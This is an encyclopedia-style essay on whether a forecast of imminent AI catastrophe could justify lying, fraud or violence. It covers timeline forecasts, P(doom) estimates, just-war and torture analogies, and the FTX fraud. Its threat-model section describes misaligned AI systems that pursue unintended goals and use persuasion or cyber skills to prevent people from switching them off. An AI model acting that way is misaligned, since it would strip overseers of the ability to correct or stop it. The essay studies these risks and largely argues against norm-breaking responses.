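# Imminent AI catastrophe as a justification for drastic or norm-breaking action

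## What is being justified, and why the expected date matters

Some of the people who study or build artificial intelligence (AI) believe that it may soon kill everyone or leave humanity with no say over its own future. Their belief revives an old question in ethics, which is whether a large enough disaster, close enough at hand, releases people from rules they would otherwise keep. The argument from imminent catastrophe has two premises. The first is that advanced AI will probably cause an enormous and irreversible disaster within a few years, and the second is that honest, lawful means will not stop it in time. The conclusion is that people may do things that morality normally forbids, such as lying, breaking the law or using force, if this makes the disaster less likely.

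Few people defend the argument in such a bare form. It still matters, partly because critics think anyone who takes the forecasts seriously is committed to it, and partly because respectable organizations make milder versions of it, as when a company says it must build a dangerous technology before a less careful rival does.

### Drastic acts and norm-breaking acts

The acts in dispute differ in whether they break a norm and in who carries them out. A norm-breaking act violates law, honesty, promises or other rules that people ordinarily rely on. A drastic act has large effects on other people that are hard to undo. An act can be one without being the other. A treaty against dangerous AI that governments back with force is an extremely drastic policy, but it may be entirely lawful. An advocate who is less than fully honest with a legislator breaks a norm, but the effects may not be drastic.

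| Act | Who acts | Norm at stake | Drastic? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforcing a treaty that bans dangerous AI | States | Possibly none, if the rules are public and lawful | Yes |
| Racing to build advanced AI before a rival | A company | Usually no law; perhaps a promise | Yes |
| Committing fraud to fund good causes | A donor | Law and honesty | Yes, for the victims |
| Lying about the evidence to win support | An advocate | Honesty | Often not |
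| Trespassing at a company's office | A protester | Law, broken openly | Rarely |
| Attacking someone | An individual | Law and the rule against violence | Yes |

The second question matters because a government can pass a law, publish it and answer for it in court or at an election, while a person acting alone acts only on his own authority. The company in the second row may break no rule while exposing everyone alive to a risk that nobody agreed to, so the fact that an act breaks no norms is poor evidence that it is harmless.

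### The disaster people have in mind

Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly every field. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches people across a wide range of intellectual work. Researchers have no agreed threshold for either. In a talk covered in NDTV's *Superintelligent AI Could Be A Year Away* (2026), Alex Turner, a former research scientist at Google DeepMind, called today's systems "spiky", meaning that they are already superhuman in parts of mathematics but still weak on some kinds of common sense. He nonetheless thought superintelligence could be a year to 18 months away.

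The usual account of an AI catastrophe starts with AI systems that can do the work of AI researchers. These systems can design successors that do the same work better, and human researchers no longer limit the pace of progress. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement, or an intelligence explosion if it happens fast.

Developers train an AI system by rewarding behaviour they like. They cannot write its goals in directly, or read them off afterwards with much confidence, so a system may behave well in training while pursuing something they never intended. This is a nuisance in a weak system but more dangerous in a capable one. Turner singled out persuasion, strategic thinking and cybersecurity as the abilities to worry about in a system that does not reliably follow human intentions. These abilities would let a system stop people from switching it off, which would make almost any goal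 easier to reach.

An AI catastrophe could mean extinction, or it could mean loss of control, in which people survive but can no longer correct the systems that run things. Writers often don't distinguish between the two. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, states the extinction view most starkly. The Greek site insider.gr, relaying a Bloomberg article in September 2026, described the book as the most extreme form of a warning that experts inside and outside the industry had given for years. Bloomberg's own answer to whether AI will kill us all was that nobody knows and it probably won't, but the odds are worryingly high.

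### What the forecasters are forecasting

An AI timeline is a person's estimate, best given as a spread of probabilities, of when AI will reach a stated level of capability. Most of the confusion starts with which level is meant. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) listed several things people may have in mind: the time until AI has a particular ability, until humans are out of the loop in AI research, until human decisions can no longer change the outcome, until AIs are visibly in charge, or until everyone is dead.

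Two forecasts from the first half of 2026 show how much the expected date matters. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the widely read intelligence-explosion scenario *AI 2027*, published its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) in April. In it, Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. (A forecaster's median is the date by which they think the event is as likely as not to have happened.) The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), published in June, put AGI at 2050.

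Much of the apparent twenty-year disagreement between the April and June forecasts comes from their definitions, and one could accept both without contradiction. An automated coder exists when an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for programming, which concerns one occupation at a handful of firms. The institute asked about a commercial system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. It also asked when most of its own panel would agree that such a system existed. The median expert gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100, and the 2050 figure assumes that it does. On that assumption, the median expert gave a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters on the panel,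 people with unusually good records at prediction, gave a median of 2047.

By November that had become much harder. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on the 10th, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote that they all now expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human team working without AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work, which they define as AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, will arrive before 2028. This second milestone is if anything harder to reach than the institute's AGI, so here the two groups really do disagree.

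Two differences explain a little of the gap. The AI Futures Project said in August that its forecasts assume AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, whereas the panel had to allow for governments and companies slowing it down. The panel also answered in April and May, before the evidence that led Lifland and his colleagues to change their forecasts. I doubt that either difference explains most of the gap.

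That evidence came mostly from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Its staff spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, with access to internal data and employees. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Ifeng) reported the main results in *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026). Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on a composite of tests had risen about 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Under other assumptions about the difficulty of the test questions, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that by October 2026 AI itself accounted for about 80% of the extra speed, and stressed how uncertain the guess was. Mowshowitz noted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that outsiders cannot fully check the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks. The result still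 surprised the forecasters. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had put the probability of an AI-driven speed-up as large as the one they now infer below 4%.

Not everyone followed them. Mowshowitz, who is no optimist, put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. Naam (2026) argued in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that, according to data on internal use at OpenAI and Google, AI manages far shorter tasks than the forecasts imply, and that the gap widened between June and October. His objection applies directly to METR's figure, because most of the tests behind it have clear goals and checkable answers, and a lot of real work has neither.

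The recent track record, however, favours earlier dates. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found nearly all of them too slow, especially those of superforecasters and the general public. Company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in December 2025 that AGI was perhaps five to ten years away; he now says 2028 or 2029, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026). 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviewed forecasts from five groups of experts and concluded that none was especially reliable, and that together they neither establish nor exclude AGI arriving soon. That still seems about right. Automated AI research before 2030 is a serious possibility, but nobody has grounds to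 treat the date as known.

### From a date for the technology to a date for the disaster

None of these dates is a forecast of when a catastrophe will happen. Davila Montenegro (2026) points out in *When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction* that predicting dangerous capabilities by 2030 is different from predicting human extinction by then. The second prediction also needs separate arguments that someone will deploy those capabilities, that they will defeat the safeguards, and that they will eliminate humanity.

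Estimates of the disaster itself differ even more than the timelines. Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at over 10% (quoted in Harford, 2026, *The problem with P(doom)*, where P(doom) means "probability of doom"). Paul Christiano, another prominent safety researcher, saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (reported in Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*). Buck Shlegeris, also a safety researcher, put the chance that AI misalignment ends normal life within a year at perhaps 20%, including through death, enslavement or collateral damage such as a major war (post quoted in Wennerberg, 2026, *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*).

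The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives lower expert figures, 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050, for a catastrophe directly caused by AI that kills more than 10% of the world's population. That is a lower bar than extinction, so the panel thought a smaller disaster much less likely than Hubinger thinks a larger one. The estimates in a December 2024 survey of researchers, reproduced in Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, lie in between. The median estimate for extinction or extreme disempowerment was 10%, with a quarter of respondents at 1% or less and a quarter at 25% or more.

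*AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay reposted in October 2026, argues that no validated method exists for producing such estimates, and that a state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of the field, came close to conceding the first point. He called 10% "not unreasonable" but added, as quoted by Harford, that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate". The essay's standard may be too strict for a government facing a real danger, since waiting for proof may mean acting too late. But a guess is a weaker basis for an act that one person decides on in private than for a law, which legislators can debate and repeal.

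### What a near date adds

The case for regulating AI does not depend on catastrophe being imminent. People accept rules on aircraft and medicines to prevent much smaller harms, and a few per cent chance of extinction at some point this century would amply justify strict rules on AI. The expected date matters only when someone wants to do something that the ordinary rules forbid.

An early expected date can make drastic action seem justified partly because it leaves less time for alternatives. Legislation takes years, and treaties often take longer. Someone who expects AGI in 2050 has time to try persuasion, fail, and try again, but someone who expects the decisive events in 2027 may conclude that only fast actions are left. For a person without public office, those include most of the actions that break norms.

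When people expect catastrophe soon, the harm that breaking norms does to their own cause also seems hardly to matter, because it takes time to arrive. Lies come out, frauds collapse, and a movement that excuses violence loses its allies. If the catastrophe doesn't come, the people who acted and everyone associated with them suffer these consequences in full.

This second step is why changes in the expected date matter so much. Lifland's median for a superhuman AI researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027, mainly because of one report. He may well have been right to change his mind. But someone who commits fraud or kills because of a forecast can't undo it if the forecast moves back next quarter. Mowshowitz argued similarly that, in general, a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows, or if it assumes everything happens in 2027 and has no fallback.

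### Who holds the belief

Much of the early worry about superintelligence came from two overlapping communities. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find and fund the most effective ways to do good, and part of it came to rank AI among the most important problems. The rationalist community grew up around LessWrong, a website Yudkowsky founded. Its members try to reason better, often by putting explicit probabilities on their beliefs. Yudkowsky also co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that began with technical research on making AI safe and now argues for an international halt to developing superintelligence.

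Two groups make this case through protest. PauseAI uses lawful demonstrations and lobbying to campaign for an international pause on the most powerful systems. Stop AI, a smaller group based in the San Francisco Bay Area, wants a permanent ban and has broken the law nonviolently, for example by blocking the doors of OpenAI's offices. Wennerberg quoted the message on its posters, "AI WILL KILL US ALL".

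Most people who expect a catastrophe reject norm-breaking, and short timelines have not obviously changed that. Lifland and colleagues, whose forecast dates are among the earliest published, responded to their forecast by calling for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. Christiano, who thinks an AI takeover is possible within six to twelve months, also called for a pause. These drastic proposals are addressed to companies and governments.

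Critics often attribute norm-breaking to them anyway. Some point to Sam Bankman-Fried, a major donor to effective altruist causes whose cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed in a fraud. Others point to a sentence in which Yudkowsky said that states should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. These examples call for different replies, because the fraud was a crime by private people and Yudkowsky was proposing what governments should do. Other critics doubt that the fear is worth taking seriously. The technology writer Paris Marx, whom Wennerberg quoted, called the apocalypse scenarios a "science fictional storyline" that serves to hype the companies' products. Wennerberg presumed that the researchers mean what they say, and the argument from imminent catastrophe could not move anyone to act unless they do.

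## The argument from imminent catastrophe, premise by premise

Suppose that the researchers mean what they say, and that they are right about how large and how close the danger is. That still falls well short of permission to do anything in particular. Spelled out in full, the argument from imminent catastrophe has six premises:

1. Advanced AI will probably cause a catastrophe.
2. The catastrophe is near.
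3. Honest and lawful means will not prevent it in time.
4. The proposed act would make it less likely.
5. The act would do less harm than good.
6. No moral constraint forbids the act anyway. (A moral constraint is a rule against a kind of act that holds even when breaking it would produce a better outcome.)

Only the first two premises are about AI. Nearly all the public argument over P(doom) and timelines concerns them, but a person could settle both and still not know whether a particular lie or fraud would help.

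Someone who is certain that AI will kill everyone in 2028 can reject a drastic act meant to prevent it without contradicting her forecast. She may think that governments could still agree on a treaty. She may think that nothing will work, including the drastic act, or that the act would make matters worse. Or she may believe that killing an innocent person is wrong even if it saves everyone else.

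The argument doesn't depend on a high probability of doom either. Someone who thinks the risk of extinction is 2% and has found a reliable way to halve it by fraud has a better case for fraud than someone who thinks the risk is 95% and has found no way to reduce it.

Breaking the rules is justified only if doing so alongside lawful efforts would work better than lawful efforts alone. Showing that lobbying and protest will probably fail isn't enough, because breaking the rules may destroy whatever small chance they have. The usual reasons for despairing of lawful means also tend to count against the alternatives. If a legislature is too slow to pass an AI law before 2028, lying to it won't make it fast enough. If companies will keep racing whatever the public thinks, frightening the public with a false story achieves little.

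### When the act is better in expectation

Whether the act would help, and whether the help is worth the harm, fits into one inequality. The act is better in expectation, meaning on average over the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities, only if

(fall in risk − rise in risk) × loss > direct harm

The fall in risk covers all the ways the act might make the catastrophe less likely, each weighted by its probability. The rise covers the ways the act might make it more likely. The loss is what the catastrophe would destroy. The direct harm is what the act does to people whether or not the catastrophe comes, such as the money a fraud takes from its victims.

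In this calculation, P(doom) only sets the maximum amount by which an act can reduce the risk. Nobody can cut a 10% risk by more than ten percentage points, and one act by a person without much power will cut it by a tiny fraction of that. Raising the estimate from 10% to 90% makes the maximum nine times larger, but it doesn't make an act such as forging a document any more effective.

Human extinction would be so great a loss that almost any crime looks minor beside it, which is a large part of the argument's appeal. Suppose an act does direct harm as bad as a thousand deaths. With about 8 billion people alive, a net reduction of 0.0000125 percentage points in the risk of extinction is enough to balance that harm. Counting future generations makes the required reduction even smaller. But a net increase of the same size doubles the damage, and a larger but still tiny increase makes the act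 far worse than the direct harm alone. Almost everything therefore depends on whether the act lowers or raises the risk, and we can't infer that from the size of the loss.

A modest change in the chance of exposure can determine whether an exaggerated warning raises or lowers the risk of extinction. Suppose an AI system misbehaves in a laboratory test, and an advocate tells the public that it tried to kill someone. If nobody exposes the exaggeration, public alarm leads to stricter rules, which cut the risk of extinction by 0.10 percentage points. If a journalist exposes it, people take later, accurate warnings less seriously, and the risk rises by 0.10 points. When the chance of exposure is 60%, the expected rise is 0.06 points and the expected fall is 0.04, so the exaggeration adds 0.02 points of risk on balance. When the chance is 40%, it removes 0.02 points instead. With 8 billion lives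 at stake, 0.02 points is 1.6 million expected deaths.

Each percentage point of error in the chance of exposure changes the result by 160,000 expected deaths. Nobody can estimate that chance so precisely, and people who want to do something tend to overrate its prospects. The two effects on extinction risk are even harder to estimate, because they require judging how much one false press release would change a risk that, as Hinton admitted, cannot itself be sensibly estimated. The figures used here are made up, and those in a real case would be more or less made up too. There is also no reason to expect the two effects to be equal. If exposure added 0.15 percentage points and success removed 0.10, the advocate would need a 60% chance of avoiding exposure to break even.

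The advocate should also compare the exaggeration with the best honest alternative rather than with silence. An accurate account of the same test might alarm fewer people and cut the risk by only 0.03 points. That still beats the exaggeration, even at its more favourable odds, because a journalist would have no false claim to expose.

Honest acts can also backfire. A truthful warning about how powerful AI is becoming may persuade an investor to fund more of it. But a false warning carries the same risk and may also be exposed, so the advocate needs a specific reason to think the lie would do more good than the truth.

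### What a near date changes

A near date leaves less time for lawful means, makes later costs seem smaller, and gives people fewer chances to learn from their mistakes. How much these effects strengthen the case depends on the whole spread of dates a person considers possible, most of which a median doesn't show.

In this example, an advocate's exaggeration lowers the risk by 0.10 points if the decisive events come before 2028, because nobody has time to expose it, and raises the risk by 0.10 points if they come later. Lifland and colleagues, who expect such AI sooner than most forecasters, gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. If the decisive events are equally likely to come by then, the exaggeration lowers the expected risk by 0.03 points at 65% and raises it by 0.03 points at 35%. Their range is therefore wide enough to change whether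 the exaggeration helps or harms. Any disaster would also come later than the capability itself, which leaves more time for someone to expose the exaggeration.

A defender could answer that a movement recovers from a scandal in ten years, so the damage matters less if the catastrophe comes later than predicted. That may be true of a single exaggeration, but it is much less true of a fraud with thousands of victims and not true at all of a killing.

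The claim that there is too little time for lawful means also looks weaker when the forecast is a range of dates rather than a single year. Someone whose median is 2027, but who gives real weight to the 2030s and 2040s, should expect a campaign or treaty to have years to work in many cases. If the date is early, the drastic act has to succeed just as quickly. A donor who plans to build a fortune by fraud and then spend it on safety research is being inconsistent, because he assumes an early date to justify the fraud but needs a late one for the plan to work.

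When there is plenty of time, people can try something, see what happens and change course. With little time they can't. An act that nobody can correct afterwards needs better evidence beforehand, so a lack of time is not in itself a reason to act boldly at once, though some take it as one. Such evidence can arrive quickly, as METR's report did. If the act will still be possible and useful in three months, little is lost by waiting, and people may learn a great deal. The exception is an option that is about to disappear, because waiting then amounts to deciding against it. That gives people a real reason to hurry, but a general belief that AGI is close doesn't show that any particular option is about to disappear.

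### Supreme emergency

The sixth premise, that no constraint forbids the act, belongs to moral philosophy. Philosophers have argued for decades about whether an emergency can override a moral rule, mostly in discussions of war and terrorism. In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), the political theorist Michael Walzer wrote that armies must never deliberately attack civilians, but he thought Britain was justified for a time in doing so when it bombed German cities during the Second World War.

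Walzer's exception applies in a "supreme emergency", when a danger is both imminent and of an unusual and horrifying kind. Even then, it permits nothing while other means of fighting and winning remain. Walzer noticed that people at war can rarely agree about how serious a danger is, so they rely on its closeness alone to argue that their backs are to the wall and anything is allowed.

After the fall of France in 1940, Hitler's armies were winning everywhere and Britain's only offensive weapon was its bombers, which could fly effectively only at night. According to a 1941 study, only about two-thirds of the planes sent out attacked their target, and only a third of those dropped their bombs within five miles of their aiming point. The bombers couldn't reasonably aim at anything smaller than a fairly large city. Walzer described the choice to bomb cities as a wager of a "determinate crime"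 against an "immeasurable evil". He thought a leader could make the wager after studying the case closely, taking the best advice and looking for alternatives, as long as the leader's view of the danger was not "hysterical or self-serving".

Walzer wrote in a later essay that even then, overriding the rule "leaves guilt behind" (quoted in Sandin's 2008 paper, *Supreme Emergencies Without the Bad Guys*). The leader also never finds out whether the crime was necessary, since victory might have come without it.

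Much of the history in Walzer's book is a warning against using his exception. Winston Churchill was already speaking of a supreme emergency in 1939, before the Allied armies had fought a battle. He wanted to mine neutral Norway's waters to stop Swedish iron ore from reaching Germany. The British laid the mines on 8 April 1940, and Germany invaded the next day, mostly in response to the months of British planning. The British had made an honest estimate of what the mining would achieve, but it was wrong: Norway was occupied, and Germany kept its ore, as it would have if Britain had left Norway alone.

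Britain's bombing of German cities outlasted the emergency that was meant to excuse it. By July 1942 Churchill acknowledged that Russian resistance and America's entry into the war had opened other ways to win. The raids continued until the spring of 1945, and the great majority of the German civilians they killed died after the emergency had passed. Similarly, scientists urged the United States to build an atomic bomb because they feared that Germany would get one first. By November 1944, when it emerged that German scientists had made little progress, the American scientists had nearly finished their work and had no control over its use. The United States dropped the bombs on Japan, which in Walzer's view had never posed a threat comparable to Germany's.

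Human extinction caused by AI would be horrifying enough to meet Walzer's condition on the nature of the danger. In the essay that Sandin quotes, Walzer named the destruction of humanity as the one loss greater than the destruction of a community. Imminence is much harder to establish. In *Supreme emergencies and the protection of non-combatants in war*, Bellamy reads Walzer as requiring a present and real danger, so fear of a future one doesn't count. Elsewhere in *Just and Unjust Wars*, Walzer sets a looser standard, "sufficient threat", for when a state may strike first. It requires a manifest intent to injure, active preparation, and a situation in which waiting is itself dangerous. AI companies are actively building the systems that people fear, but hardly anyone thinks the companies intend to kill people. Meeting this standard also wouldn't justify harming bystanders, because it only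 permits a first strike against an enemy state.

Walzer also limited his exception to political leaders acting on behalf of a community. He denied that private people may attack the innocent even to save their own lives, and admitted that he couldn't fully explain why communities should have more latitude. A person acting alone on a forecast about AI therefore can't rely on the exception without further argument.

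Sandin asked whether the exception could cover a danger that nobody intends, such as a plague. In his example, a deadly new flu virus is emerging among a group of farmers because they live so close to their animals. The farmers don't know this, there is no time to educate them, and the only way to save everyone else is to do something terrible to them, such as force-feeding them drugs that are sometimes lethal. He concluded that a version of Walzer's doctrine could be stretched to cover such a case, but that the doctrine itself was very doubtful. The AI case lies between his plague and Walzer's war, because people are building the dangerous technology, but without malice.

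One of Sandin's objections concerns whether a drastic act would raise or lower the risk. Walzer's only limit on what people may do in a supreme emergency is that they must not cause an even worse disaster. But emergencies are urgent and chaotic, so the circumstances that seem to permit the act probably also make people worse than usual at foreseeing its results.

Bellamy rejected the exception. He argued that it contradicts Walzer's theory of rights and weakens the most important rule protecting civilians. He also thought the history was wrong, since Britain in 1940 had considerable help from Australia, Canada and India. He considered bombing civilians poor strategy as well. In his view, there are always better alternatives, so Walzer's requirement that no other means remain can never be met. That is a strong claim, since it covers every possible war. Lund (2011), in *Reconsidering “Supreme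 Emergencies”*, defended Walzer by stressing how narrowly he had limited the exception.

Jeremy Waldron raised a different difficulty in *Reflections on “Supreme Emergency”* by asking whether a society's enemies could use the same exception. In the case of AI, someone who thinks a rival country will enslave the world if it builds superintelligence first can also claim a supreme emergency, and so can someone who thinks a pause will cause millions of deaths by delaying cures. If believing in a catastrophe is enough to permit drastic action, all of them may take it, and they will take it against one another.

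The philosopher Brian Orend proposed rules for people in a supreme emergency. According to Sandin, they must act only as a last resort, publicly declare what they intend to do, appeal to the international community, act only for the sake of survival, and have a reasonable chance of success. Sandin objected that a public declaration may defeat the purpose, since the farmers in his example would hide from the doctors. The same is true of anything that works by surprise or concealment, so a secret fraud can never satisfy Orend's rules.

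### The ticking bomb

The best-known example of an emergency exception is an invented one. In the version given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on torture, terrorists have hidden a small nuclear device in London, and the police have caught their leader. He won't say where it is, there is no time to evacuate the city, and torturing him offers a reasonable chance of finding it. The entry's case for torture has five parts:

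- The police reasonably believe that torture will probably save thousands of lives.
- They know that there is no other way.
- The threat is more or less imminent.
- The people in danger are innocent.
- The police know that the man is responsible for the danger.

Many philosophers object to using the ticking-bomb example at all, as McMahan notes in *Torture and Method in Moral Philosophy*. Henry Shue, whose objections the Prindle Institute (2022) summarises, thinks the example is too ideal because it assumes that the police have the right man, that he will promptly tell the truth, and that they will never torture again. He also thinks it is too abstract because it leaves out the institutions a state needs in order to torture anyone. Michael Davis allows that torture might be justified in imaginary cases, but thinks that no such case has ever occurred or ever will.

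Davis's claim seems too strong. The encyclopedia entry includes a case from a former Australian police officer, in which a man stole a car with a three-year-old asleep in the back and abandoned it in extreme heat. The police caught him and beat him until he told them where the car was, and they found the child alive but badly dehydrated. The beating met nearly all the conditions, whether or not it was wrong.

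The kidnapping case met these conditions because the police knew who had taken the child and roughly how long the child could survive, and they could check the kidnapper's answer by going to the place he named. Hardly any of this carries over to AI. A person who commits a crime to prevent an AI catastrophe doesn't know that the catastrophe is coming or that the crime will prevent it. If no catastrophe follows, that won't show that the crime averted it.

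The same entry also points out that if a threat is truly imminent, as with a suicide bomber, there is no time to torture anyone, and if it isn't, there is usually time to try something else. Torture could therefore be justified only in the narrow range of cases where there is time for it but not for an alternative. Similarly, an AI disaster that left no time for any lawful response would often leave no time for fraud or sabotage either.

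Even people who accept the exception in a single case may refuse to make it a rule. The entry concludes that torture may sometimes be the best thing to do but should still be illegal, because laws have to cover many situations and institutions are hard to reform once a practice takes hold in them. The United Nations Convention Against Torture, which Spagnoli quotes in *The Little Door to Hell*, allows "no exceptional circumstances whatsoever". Breaking norms over AI is harder to defend as a single exception. The danger may last for years and many people believe in it, so a permission based on that belief would function as a rule from the start.

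### How bad does it have to get?

Both examples raise a more general dispute about whether good enough results can justify any act. Deontologists hold that some acts are wrong even when they would produce the best results, and absolutists hold that such acts remain wrong whatever the consequences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007) cites Kant's endorsement of the saying "do justice though the world perish", which would apply literally if AI threatened to destroy the world.

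Threshold deontologists think that moral rules hold until the consequences of obeying them become bad enough, at which point consequences decide. On this view, it might be wrong to torture an innocent person to save two lives but permissible to do it to save a thousand. In the simple version, the threshold is the same for every rule. In the sliding-scale version, a worse wrong needs a worse disaster to justify it, so it takes far less to justify stepping on a snail than stepping on a baby.

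Consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, don't need a special permission for emergencies. They can go straight to the expected-value test.

The usual complaint about thresholds is that they are arbitrary, since there seems to be no reason to choose a thousand lives over nine hundred or two thousand. They also give strange results. If the total is one life short, it seems that someone could make killing an innocent person permissible by putting one more bystander in danger, and then save everyone by killing. And if large enough consequences can outweigh the rule, it is unclear how the theory differs from a consequentialism that gives extra weight to one's own wrongdoing. These problems are real, but most people's moral views probably include something like a threshold, and cases can be clear on either side of an unclear boundary.

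Extinction is past any threshold anyone would propose, so a threshold deontologist who knew that one lie would prevent it could tell the lie. The view is harder to apply when the lie would only change the odds. An act that cuts the risk of extinction by 0.02 percentage points saves 1.6 million lives in expectation, but it has only one chance in 5,000 of preventing the disaster. If the threshold applies to expected lives and is set at a thousand, killing is permitted whenever someone expects it to cut the risk by slightly more than a hundred-thousandth of a percentage point. Such a rule would hardly ever restrain anyone who thinks they can affect what happens with AI.

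It makes more sense to require that the act itself have a good chance of preventing the disaster, as it does when the police know they are holding the right man. Very little that a private person could do about AI meets that standard. A government might come closer, since it can pass laws and enforce them for years.

### "We are all dead otherwise"

Some people try to avoid all of this by appealing to despair. They argue that if everyone is going to die anyway, the only futures worth planning for are those in which their scheme works, so they should act as if it will. The expected-value test seems to support them, because if everyone will die without the scheme, trying it can't make the outcome worse.

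Yudkowsky answered this argument in 2022, in a post that otherwise took a very bleak view of humanity's chances. As *MIRI’s “Death with Dignity” in 60 seconds* summarises his proposal, people who see no decent chance of survival shouldn't talk themselves into believing in one, because a false belief leaks into the other beliefs connected with it. They should change their goal instead, and try to improve the log-odds of survival. (The odds are the chance of survival divided by the chance of extinction, and their logarithm goes up by the same amount each time the odds double.)

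Doubling the odds raises a 50% chance of survival to 67%, but a 1% chance only to about 2%. So an effort that multiplies the odds by a fixed amount adds fewer percentage points when survival is very unlikely than when its chances are about even. People who treat a very high P(doom) as a reason for desperate measures usually assume it adds more.

Yudkowsky's main answer to the scheme's defender was that making convenient assumptions becomes a habit. When people who have made one meet another unwelcome fact, they reason that if it is true they are doomed, so they may as well suppose it is false. Each step looks harmless, and they rarely keep count. If someone makes five independent assumptions, each with a 20% chance of being true, the chance that all five hold is about one in 3,000, so that person is planning for a world that almost certainly doesn't exist. Yudkowsky thought that if the expected-value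 argument could justify betting everything on an improbable assumption, it could do so only once in a lifetime.

Yudkowsky also doubted that the schemes were as likely to work as they seemed. In his view, a plan that looks 40% likely to succeed has essentially no chance in an unfamiliar field where many things can go wrong. Such schemes often do active harm, because their inventors answer every objection by saying that everyone will die otherwise. They also draw effort away from people who are working on the problem as it is. He expected that if humanity survives, it will be because something went unexpectedly well and people were in a position to use it. A reckless scheme can ruin that chance, and its inventor won't notice because they have already dismissed the possibility.

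A long shot can still be worth taking. If someone has only one plan, with a 1% chance of success, and no chance of avoiding catastrophe without it, trying it gives the better expected outcome, moral constraints aside. But this holds only if the chance without the plan is zero. A forecaster who puts the probability of catastrophe at 99% leaves a 1% chance of avoiding it, which a bad plan could destroy.

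Most people who fear an AI catastrophe aren't close to certain that one will happen. Hubinger, for example, put the risk at over 10%. If the risk is 10%, a desperate act can lower it by at most ten percentage points but could raise it by as much as ninety.

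## Ends and means after the collapse of FTX

Critics who say that this kind of expected-value reasoning leads to crime usually have Sam Bankman-Fried in mind. The founder of FTX promised to give his fortune away and talked about doing good in those terms, but he also took billions of dollars from his customers. AI was among the causes he funded, so people often cite him as a warning about anyone who thinks the stakes are high enough to justify breaking rules. It is less clear whether his beliefs about AI had much to do with the fraud.

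### What the courts found

FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, held customers' cash and cryptocurrency and told them their deposits were safe. Bankman-Fried also controlled Alameda Research, a trading firm. Gary Wang, who co-founded FTX, testified that a change to the exchange's code in 2019 let Alameda run a negative balance, which ordinary customers couldn't do. When lenders recalled their loans to Alameda in June 2022, Alameda repaid them with FTX customers' deposits. Caroline Ellison, who ran Alameda, testified that she made the repayments on Bankman-Fried's instructions and then sent a lender a misleading balance sheet.

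FTX collapsed that November. Customers lost about $8 billion, investors $1.7 billion and lenders $1.3 billion, according to the trial judge, Lewis Kaplan, cited in Associated Press' *Appeals court upholds FTX co-founder Sam Bankman-Fried’s fraud conviction* (2026). A jury convicted Bankman-Fried on all seven counts in 2023, and Kaplan sentenced him to 25 years in prison the following March. Kaplan said Bankman-Fried had known he was doing wrong but had "made a very bad bet about the likelihood of getting caught" (The Spokesman-Review, *Sam Bankman-Fried loses bid to overturn crypto fraud conviction*).

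On appeal, Bankman-Fried mainly argued that FTX had enough assets to repay everyone, and that Kaplan had wrongly stopped him from showing this to the jury. On 12 June 2026 three appeal judges unanimously rejected this argument. Judge Barrington Parker wrote that Bankman-Fried defrauded customers when their money went to Alameda, "regardless of how strongly he believed he might later return the money". The judges relied partly on *Kousisis v. United States*, a 2025 Supreme Court decision that a person can commit fraud without meaning to cause a financial loss.

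Bankman-Fried petitioned the Supreme Court on 10 September to hear his case, and his petition also calls the $11 billion forfeiture order an excessive fine, according to The Block's *Sam Bankman-Fried asks Supreme Court to overturn fraud conviction* (2026). The government has until 16 November to respond, according to EconoTimes' *Bankman-Fried’s $11.02 Billion Forfeiture Stands Apart From FTX Payouts* (2026). He is also seeking a presidential pardon, though the Senate unanimously passed a resolution against one in July.

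His claim about the assets is partly true. The bankruptcy estate has repaid customers with interest, partly by selling Anthropic shares that FTX had bought. But The Economist's *Sam Bankman-Fried says he has paid his debts* notes that the estate valued customers' holdings at November 2022 prices, so someone who had kept a bitcoin at FTX missed all of its later rise. At the sentencing, Kaplan compared Bankman-Fried to a thief who takes stolen money to Las Vegas, wins, and asks for a shorter sentence because he can pay it back.

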